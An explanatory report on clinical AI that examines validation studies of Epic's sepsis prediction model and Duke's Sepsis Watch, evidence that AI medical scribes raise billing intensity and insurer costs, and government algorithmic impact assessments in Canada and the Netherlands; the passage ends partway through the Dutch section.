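Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can destroy organs within hours. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Treatment is fairly standard once doctors recognise the condition, but no single test confirms it, and blood cultures take a day or two. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in deaths. If the delay itself causes those deaths, a warning a few hours before staff would have noticed the condition could save lives.

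The clinician who receives the alert has to open the patient's record, decide whether infection or something else explains the abnormal readings, and perhaps order tests, antibiotics and fluids. A false alarm wastes the clinician's time and can lead to treatment that harms the patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis flag for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure at a hospital in Nevada. The usual treatment for sepsis includes intravenous fluids, but she was on dialysis, and failing kidneys cannot clear extra fluid. According to an incident database that carries the article, a clinician intervened.

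### Epic's model in Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It had developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software scores every patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021.

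The researchers examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the sepsis cases, and missed the other 1,709. About one flag in eight was therefore correct. The researchers also compared the model with the status quo by checking which of these patients doctors had already treated in time. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whose care the alert might have improved.

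The study's best-known result is an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, which means that the model would score a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objects to both choices because hospitals and departments bill differently and clinicians miss cases. He says Epic had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at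 the time it was recognized by clinicians".

The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies, though diagnostic codes still played a part, and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. The exclusion matters because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score, and the model would then seem to have predicted what the doctor already knew. The records included the staff's own reactions, as they had with the pneumonia model.

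Two other evaluations cited by Dutta and colleagues support this explanation. Cull and colleagues (2023) identified sepsis by billing codes, roughly as Epic had, and got an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted all scores up to the onset of sepsis. When they counted only scores from before treatment began, which is when an early warning is supposed to help, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Singh's criticism was that Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital hoping to treat people sooner, not that it had miscalculated.

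### One model in many hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. The spread of results matters more than the average. One of the three studies covered nine hospitals in a network, and its authors gave Patel and colleagues the results for each hospital.

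| Hospital | Stays with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model was barely better than guessing at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. It also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Hospital H does not fit the pattern, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or other illness. Still, the average alone would have badly misled a buyer about the model's performance at hospital A.

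Epic replied, in a statement to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site. The sepsis studies did mostly cover the first-generation model, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, according to Epic, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version.

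### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Instead of relying on one fixed equation, it can be trained by each health system on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the four fairly, the study used the score at which the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each one.

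| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The newer version did perform better than the first, which was still running in the background on the same patients and had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. But a hospital cannot adopt another hospital's threshold, because the score that caught 60 per cent of cases at Emory would have caught far fewer in Michigan.

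The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. Epic advises against trusting the model's scores in that period, so Wong and colleagues left these patients out. If they had counted these patients as missed, the model would have caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60 per cent.

An AUC can also be higher because the data include many patients who are easy to distinguish from those with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at nine hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and found an AUC of 0.89 across all patients. Two-thirds of those patients had gone home from the emergency department. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients without sepsis are ill enough to be admitted, and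 the model scores a patient with sepsis above them 75 per cent of the time. The other 70 have minor problems such as sprained ankles, and the model scores a patient with sepsis above them 95 per cent of the time. The overall AUC is then 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.89. The lower figure is more useful for a hospital ward, because staff don't need a model to tell sepsis from a minor injury.

The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same scores. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use to report their quality of care, and 0.85 under the one designed for national surveillance. Under the definition the model was trained on, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Their statement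 that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis is therefore too generous to the model.

Even with the better model, most alerts are false. With a 12-hour prediction window, staff in Wong and colleagues' study would have had to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

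### How Duke built Sepsis Watch

Duke had already tried an alert that failed. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. In 2016 a group of Duke doctors proposed another attempt. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who were part of the team, describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*.

The team spent much of the first year working out what the problem was. Clinicians told them that most failures came from not following through on treatment, and fewer from not noticing sepsis. The federal treatment protocol has dozens of steps to complete within six hours. So the team designed most of the software's functions to track whether staff had completed those steps. A hospital that began by looking for a prediction model could easily have missed this problem, because an accurate prediction doesn't help a patient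 if staff forget to order the second blood test.

In the second year, the team trained a neural network on about 32 million data points from Duke's own records. They then ran it silently for three months. Its first four users were clinicians who had helped design it. The team also registered a clinical trial with outcome measures fixed in advance, set up an outside safety board, and openly discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. The project took about two and a half years from proposal to launch.

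Sepsis Watch shows its warnings to nurses instead of interrupting doctors with pop-ups. The nurses are from the hospital's rapid response team, which normally goes to patients who are getting worse, and they watch a tablet that shows everyone in the emergency department. A red card means the patient has a high risk of sepsis, and a black card means the patient already meets the criteria. For either colour, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees that it is probably sepsis, the nurse monitors the treatment until it is complete.

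At the threshold Duke chose, 20 per cent of high-risk flags were correct. For Epic's second version, the figure was 13 to 26 per cent across the four health systems. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the definitions, patients and time limits differ, but they suggest that Duke's advantage came from having a nurse examine the flags first, which took up the nurse's time, rather than from a dramatically lower rate of false alarms.

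### The nurses' unplanned work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project through ethnography, which means observing people at work and talking to them at length in their own setting. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an account from before the launch, draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Over the whole project, the fieldwork totaled 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. A separate funder paid for the fieldwork, but Elish also wrote with the Duke team and so was not a complete outsider.

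Elish and Watkins reported the main findings in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They argue that a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, and that somebody has to repair them before the technology can work. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair. In a presentation on health technology policy that draws on their study, Walker (2024) describes such work as often undervalued and "unplanned for".

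Differences in rank caused much of the friction. Duke had told the nurses firmly that they could not diagnose or treat sepsis themselves. This was a cautious choice that kept the decision with the doctor, but it made nurses responsible for getting something done that they had no authority to do. The nurses also called from elsewhere in the hospital, and many of the doctors did not know them. One nurse thought that telling an emergency doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well".

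So the nurses developed their own methods. Before calling, a nurse would check the full record for what the doctor had already done. Early in the conversation, the nurse would mention a detail from the record and ask whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. Nobody on the design team had planned this step. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* explains that the nurses also drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call part of this work emotional labour, the effort of managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a job.

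*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses generally trusted the system, but the doctors were less enthusiastic. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later, so the warning added nothing to what the doctor already suspected. Some had at first worried that a recorded warning could be used against them in a malpractice suit. Yet one doctor also admitted to being more alert to sepsis because the people "upstairs" might call at any moment. A comparison of flagged and unflagged patients would miss this effect on the department.

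The sample was only 15 people. Department leaders invited them, and four had helped to develop the system, so the participants may have viewed it more favorably than the average staff member would. The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of problems occurred than of how common each one was.

The nurses also became skilled at assessing sepsis from a distance, using only the record, which runs against Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that staff who work with AI will lose expertise. Sendak and colleagues leave open whether the emergency doctors' own skill changed.

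### Whether patients did better

Accuracy and smooth cooperation matter only as ways to improve patients' outcomes. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study, by Cull and colleagues, suggesting that Epic's model had done so. After a hospital introduced alerts based on the model, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 per cent. But the study compared the periods before and after, and identified sepsis from billing codes. If alerts lead staff to record milder cases, the death rate falls even when nobody is saved. For example, if 100 patients were recorded as having sepsis before the alerts and 20 died, the death rate was 20 per cent. With alerts, staff might also record 40 patients with milder sepsis whom they would once have missed, two of whom die, as they would have without the alerts. The death rate then falls to about 16 per cent, although the same people have died.

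The nurses believed that Sepsis Watch had improved treatment, partly because the team showed them data indicating that it had. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review article, also credits the system with better compliance with the treatment protocol, but the percentages it cites as support describe care before the system was introduced. Any effect on patients should be judged from the registered trial, not from the interviews or accuracy tests.

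The differences between the two tools should not all be attributed to implementation. Duke is a large research hospital with its own innovation team, and it trained its model on its own patients. A cleaner test would give several hospitals the same model, with half sending alerts straight to doctors and half having nurses screen them first.

### Can fieldwork forecast the next hospital?

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) later measured the accuracy of Sepsis Watch at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. These are excellent figures, even allowing for the many easy cases in any emergency department, but they don't show who would make the telephone calls.

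A member of the Duke team had told Elish that the model would need to be validated again before moving to another hospital. Her own findings would also need to be checked there, because another hospital might have no rapid response nurses to spare, or its nurses might work close to the doctors and know them well. The Duke doctors expected the tool to be more useful in places with fewer resources or less experienced staff. That is plausible, but they were guessing about hospitals where they didn't work.

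How people will use a system is also uncertain. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a preventive care programme, criticises earlier theories for blaming such problems on design and neglecting how users' actions contribute to them. At Duke, the calls were more welcome because the nurses read the patient's record first. The same software might have failed with nurses who only read out the risk score and hung up.

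The conditional forecasts probably do carry over to other hospitals. If the person who receives a warning ranks below the person who must act on it, someone will need time and tact to get the message across. If the model gives weight to tests that doctors order when they already suspect the diagnosis, doctors will complain of being told what they know. A second hospital can check whether each condition holds before it buys a system. Fieldwork at one hospital cannot show how often these forecasts would come true. Researchers could test them by writing them down before a launch and sending an observer who hasn't read them.

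### What a buyer can check before switching it on

A hospital that buys a finished product can no longer define the problem itself, as Duke did, but it can ask the supplier how it defined sepsis, when it considered sepsis to begin, and whether any input depends on staff having already acted. It can also ask its own clinicians whether patients suffer more from late recognition or from unfinished treatment, because a better alert is the wrong purchase if unfinished treatment is the bigger problem.

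The hospital can then run the model silently, as Patel and colleagues recommend and Mass General Brigham did. A silent trial measures accuracy more cleanly than a test after launch, because live alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so the model can help create the cases it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues worried about this effect in their own study but were reassured that recorded sepsis had not increased.

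The silent trial also provides an estimate of the workload. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error at Mass General Brigham, the model flagged 21.2 per cent of encounters, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would have had sepsis. If each flag took a nurse ten minutes, the system would need about 42 hours of nursing time every day. Managers can compare that with the staff they have, raise the threshold, or restrict alerts to the emergency department, where the model did best. They should also make this calculation separately for each hospital and each group of patients, because the results varied so much.

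A silent trial cannot reveal delays such as a nurse waiting an hour for a doctor who is busy resuscitating someone. To find these, the hospital needs a live pilot in one department, with an observer present and the nurses' time budgeted from the start. All this testing is best done early, before patient care depends on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the four health systems already relied on the alerts and could not turn them off.

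## AI note-taking in clinics and the cost of care

A hospital can test a sepsis alert on its own wards because the alert mostly affects its own patients and staff. An ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, can also raise costs for people who never enter the clinic. American insurers pay for a visit according to a code that the note must support, and a fuller note often supports a more expensive code. The extra spending on one doctor is too small for an insurer to notice, but once many thousands of doctors use scribes, insurers may spend noticeably more and respond by cutting the fees they pay, including to clinics without scribes.

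The doctor starts the AI scribe on a phone. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, a language model condenses the transcript into a structured note, and the doctor checks the note before it enters the patient's record. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's report *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) counted about 60 competing products. Doctors asked for these tools because paperwork was wearing them out. The US Government Accountability Office's briefing *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) reports that American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, seven of them on administration. It also cites surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026.

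### From a conversation to a payment

American doctors bill most office visits by level, from 1 to 5 for a patient they already know. The level depends on either the time the doctor spends or the difficulty of the medical decisions. If a doctor renews prescriptions for a patient with stable diabetes and stable high blood pressure, a note that covers both conditions supports level 4, but a note that mentions only the diabetes usually supports level 3. A doctor writing notes late in the evening may leave out the blood pressure, but an AI scribe that recorded the discussion will probably include it.

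Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, assigns each service a number of relative value units and in 2025 paid about $32 per unit. Private insurers negotiate their own prices. "Coding intensity" usually means how high the billing levels are, and how many diagnoses doctors record, across a set of visits. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes of the analytics company Trilliant Health gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130 for the same treatment.

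### Two randomised trials

*NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of scribes in December 2025. One of them, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial lasted two months, and physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5 per cent with Nabla compared with the control group. It fell by 1.7 per cent with DAX, which was well within the margin of error. With either product, scores on a burnout survey improved by almost 3 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

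The other trial, by Afshar and colleagues, had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but the timing is random. It followed 66 practitioners in two states for 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* attributes the trial to *The New England Journal of Medicine*, but its own reference lists *NEJM AI*, a separate journal. Practitioners spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on notes. Their score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, though they knew they had the new tool and may have answered partly out of enthusiasm. After-hours work also fell, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3 per cent of days.

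Neither trial was designed to measure the level at which visits were billed, the cost to insurers or the health of patients. The second came closest, because professional coders reviewed the diagnosis codes and found that they had improved. Even a trial that recorded every bill would not have detected a later cut in an insurer's fees if the cut applied to doctors with and without a scribe. The bail trial in Dane County also could not detect anything that changed the whole court.

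### Billing after adoption

The best evidence on billing comes from observational studies that compare changes over the same period between doctors who got a scribe and those who did not. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The 698 adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and saw 0.80 more patients a week. UCSF's own summary puts these increases at 5.8 per cent and 2.8 per cent. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from more visits and half from more RVUs per visit.

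*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians with scribes to 6,772 without them at five academic health systems. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week. They brought in an estimated $167 more a month for office visits, with a margin of error from $87 to $248. At $100 a visit, the additional patients alone would bring in about $212 a month, which is more than the estimated increase. The study therefore shows no sign of a large rise in coding intensity, although it could have missed a modest one. UCSF was one of the five systems, so the two studies are not independent.

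Other estimates are much higher. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) describes how McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, compared 23 clinicians before and during a pilot. *Administrative AI* (Peterson Health Technology Institute, 2026) quotes a gain of $1,004 per provider per month at one health system. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) repeats the figure, but it comes from a document on the website of Suki, a company that sells AI scribes.

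| Source | What it compares adopters with | Extra revenue per clinician per month |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Clinicians without scribes at five systems | $167 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | Physicians without scribes at one system | $254 |
| Suki's document | One system before adoption | $1,004 |
| Frost and colleagues | The same 23 clinicians before the pilot | $2,629, including $379 from higher levels |

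The two smallest figures are the most credible, because anything else that raised billing in those years, such as sicker patients, would have affected the comparison group too. But most of the doctors who used a scribe chose to, and they may already have been planning to see more patients. Even an extra $167 a month per clinician would cost about $1 billion a year across half a million clinicians.

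### A trend that started before the scribes

Trilliant Health's figures are the most alarming. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points at six health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. The share for established patients rose by 7 to 12 points.

Scribes can explain only part of this. The five academic systems began introducing scribes in June 2023, and UCSF's broad rollout started in March 2024. If Trilliant's six systems followed a similar timetable, most of the period had passed before their doctors had scribes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute also notes that the share of complex visits had been growing for a decade, partly because patients were getting older and sicker.

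The rules for choosing a level also changed in January 2021, in the middle of the period Trilliant studied. Before then, the level depended on the doctor's decisions and on how detailed a history and physical examination the doctor had documented. A visit had to reach the level on all three criteria for a new patient, but on only two for an established patient. The new rules dropped history and examination as criteria, which made high levels easier to justify even for doctors who didn't use AI. The requirements were relaxed most for new patients, the group in which Trilliant found the largest rise.

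Oakes describes no comparison with health systems that had no scribes, which would have shown how much of the rise happened everywhere. A rough calculation suggests that scribes caused only a small part of it. At McLeod, the share of established patients' visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by about 3.4 percentage points among clinicians who used the scribe. If half of a system's doctors used one and had the same increase, the system's average would rise by 1.7 points, well short of the 7-to-12-point rise.

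### More care, fuller records or overstatement

Higher billing could mean that doctors deliver more care, that their notes record it more completely, or that their notes exaggerate it. More care is clearly part of the explanation, since adopters in both controlled studies saw more patients. But seeing more patients does not easily explain the increase in RVUs per visit at UCSF unless doctors also did more in each visit, and Holmgren and colleagues say they cannot tell whether doctors did.

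Oakes favours the second explanation, that doctors used to bill too low and scribes help them follow the rules. Trilliant's main customers are hospitals, which would prefer this explanation, but it also has independent support. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians commonly omit long-standing conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. The coders' finding in the stepped-wedge trial also fits, although diagnosis codes are not the same as visit levels.

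There is little direct evidence about exaggeration. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that UCSF found no increase in denied claims and that two Stanford researchers concluded that scribes raise productivity "without compromising billing integrity". That conclusion goes too far, because an insurer can pay a claim without reading the note behind it, and paying a claim at a lower level does not count as a denial.

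A better test would have independent coders listen to a random sample of recordings and decide what billing level each visit deserved, without knowing what the clinic had billed. If clinics with scribes billed closer to the coders' level than clinics without, their records would be more accurate. If they billed above it more often, they would be overstating the care they gave. However, GAO warns that some products don't keep the recordings or transcripts, so clinics using those products couldn't be tested this way.

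A visit accurately billed at level 4 costs the payer as much as one exaggerated to level 4. This doesn't make the accurate bill unfair, since doctors with complicated patients lose money when their notes are incomplete, and better records could direct more of the budget to those patients. But insurers agreed to current prices when many notes were incomplete, so if every note becomes complete, total spending will rise at the same prices.

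### How insurers have responded

Insurers and scribe companies both have money at stake in this argument. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, blames AI-assisted coding for about $942 million in extra costs over two years, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Companies that sell the tools reply that they are correcting years of under-documentation. The $942 million is also a poor measure of how much scribes in clinics add to costs, because about 70 per cent of it came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

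According to Dai and colleagues, the insurer Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower in October 2025 unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Other insurers compare each doctor's levels with those of colleagues who have similar patients. Several have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict them. Lowering levels automatically gives clinics another reason to buy a scribe, since a fuller note is the best defence against a cut.

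An insurer can also lower the fees it pays to all clinics. In a hypothetical example, ten clinics each bill one insurer for 1,000 visits, half at $130 and half at $100. Seven of them adopt AI scribes, and their share of $130 visits rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The insurer then cuts all its fees until its total spending returns to its original level.

| Stage | Average payment with a scribe | Average payment without | Insurer's total |
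|---|---|---|---|
| Before scribes | – | $115.00 | $1,150,000 |
| Seven clinics adopt | $118.00 | $115.00 | $1,171,000 |
| Insurer cuts fees by 1.8% | $115.88 | $112.94 | $1,150,000 |
| All ten adopt, and the cut grows to 2.5% | $115.00 | – | $1,150,000 |

The three clinics without scribes lose about $2 a visit without having changed anything. Once they adopt too, all ten are back at $115 and have a subscription to pay. A researcher who compared the two groups in the third row would also overestimate how much adopters gained. The gap between the groups is $2.94 a visit, but only 88 cents of it is the adopters' gain, and the rest is the other clinics' loss.

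No study has yet measured such losses. The Peterson Health Technology Institute expects them to fall on smaller, rural and independent providers, which are less likely to have these tools. If insurers do not cut the fees they pay providers, patients pay more through their share of each bill and through premiums. According to DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), health plans already rank scribe-driven billing among their main cost pressures for 2027 in a report by the consultancy PwC. Insurers, however, benefit when others are blamed for higher premiums.

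Insurers can also gain from fuller notes. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private plans a fixed sum per member, adjusted for the illnesses on record, so more recorded diagnoses bring the plan more money at taxpayers' expense until the government changes the formula. The same company may therefore challenge a doctor's bill for a level 4 visit in one line of business and welcome the doctor's longer list of diagnoses in another.

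### The national study

Researchers at the University of Minnesota are using Medicare claims from across the country to study clinicians before and after their health systems adopted AI scribes. They will examine how many patients clinicians see, how intensively they code, and how much each contributes to spending (McDill, 2026). The National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation is funding the work, which is due to finish in December 2026.

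The study could settle how much of the increase comes from extra visits, and whether the small effects at academic centres hold elsewhere. In April, Axios reported that insurers and hospitals in a working group agreed coding intensity had risen, especially in 2025, but that good data for that year did not yet exist. However, claims contain billing codes without what was said during the visit, so they cannot be used to distinguish complete records from exaggerated ones. Medicare claims also do not show how private insurers change their fees.

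### What hospitals tested before they bought

McLeod's selection process was unusually careful. Staff acted out 15 scripted consultations, with difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted each other, while AI scribes from four companies took notes. A panel of 25 people ranked three companies' notes without knowing which company wrote each set. The company that won on note quality then lost the next round to a rival with more features, including voice-guided help with billing and coding.

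In the 90-day pilot that followed, McLeod measured time spent on notes, after-hours work, billing levels and satisfaction. Managers had asked doctors to use any time saved to finish work earlier rather than see more patients, but doctors saw 8.5 per cent more established patients. Billing visibly moved to higher levels, and Frost and colleagues counted the revenue as a reason to invest.

Patients at McLeod also seemed to notice a difference. The share who said their clinician definitely listened carefully rose by 8.4 points between the eight months before the pilot and the eight months after it, and trust rose by 7.5 points. Overall ratings and willingness to recommend the clinician did not change significantly. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were 21 clinicians, no comparison group and a response rate of about a third. It fits a Permanente Medical Group survey, cited by the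 Peterson Health Technology Institute, in which 81 per cent of patients said their doctor looked at the computer less. However, clinicians in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reported that a few patients had refused to be recorded because of privacy concerns.

Many other hospitals focused on how the tools affected their doctors. Sutter Health in California measured time spent on notes, job satisfaction and mental effort, as Stults, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*. One executive told the Peterson institute's taskforce that doctors' happiness "was enough of a strategy early on". These measures made sense because hospitals were trying to reduce burnout, but none of them would show a rise in what patients and insurers pay.

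Anyone who knew the payment rules could have predicted the direction of the effect, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute did so in March 2025, before either controlled billing study appeared. It wrote that scribes would probably support higher-level coding under existing incentives, and that this might raise spending even if the codes were accurate. Its taskforce included companies already adding coding features, so it had more than the payment rules to go on. Nobody could have predicted from the rules alone how large the effect would be, or how many extra patients doctors would choose to see.

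AI scribes do not automatically lead to higher coding. When Ochsner Health in Louisiana first used one, its patients looked less ill on paper than before, which can lower payments that depend on recorded illness. Ochsner asked the developer for prompts that would remind doctors to document particular diagnoses. A forecaster who considered only the software might have expected revenue to fall, overlooking the hospital's incentive to fix the problem. Hospitals are much less likely to ask for a correction when an error brings in money, so checking coded levels against recordings falls more naturally to Medicare and private insurers.

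## Impact assessments required by governments

Some governments require public bodies to write an impact assessment, which sets out an AI system's likely effects and what officials will do about them. Canada has required one from federal departments since 2019. Dutch public bodies use a guide to fundamental rights, and the European Union's AI Act will require a similar assessment from December 2027.

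### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme must normally complete the impact assessment and publish the results before the system goes into production. Systems in test environments are exempt. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government has revised the assessment's questions and scoring since the directive took effect.

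Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a team fills in a questionnaire at the start of the design stage and again just before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. The team must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps taken to reduce that risk. The last column of the table gives scores for an invented benefits office that wants a model to pick out claims for closer review.

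| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 24 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The office's score of 90 points is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts the project at Level III of four. A project that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 available mitigation points gets 15 per cent off its risk score. The office would need at least 62 mitigation points to qualify, which would lower its score to 76.5, or 45 per cent of the maximum, and move the project down to Level II.

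The level determines how much expert review and human involvement a system needs. The requirements in this table are from the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
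| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts, or a peer-reviewed article | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. In the example, a single mitigation point determines whether a person must make the final decision. How much this requirement protects a claimant depends on whether staff simply follow the score, as Austria's highest administrative court recognised in the AMAS case.

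The weights can produce odd results. A project that got every possible point for its impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. Teams must also choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it gives teams a lower score for not knowing. If the benefits office lost six points because it could not find out where its training data came from, it would score 49.7 per cent and drop to Level II without any mitigation. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, published by Research Money, quotes an early critic who objected that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

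The questions on impact cover clients' rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health and money, as well as ecosystems and whether a decision can be reversed. They mostly leave out effects on the institution itself. A department could answer all of them thoroughly without considering whether its staff would still know how to do the job in five years.

### One completed Dutch assessment

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) has no points or levels. Officials discuss its questions as a group and write down their answers. The 2022 edition has four parts:

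1. Why: the problem, the aim, the legal basis and who is responsible.
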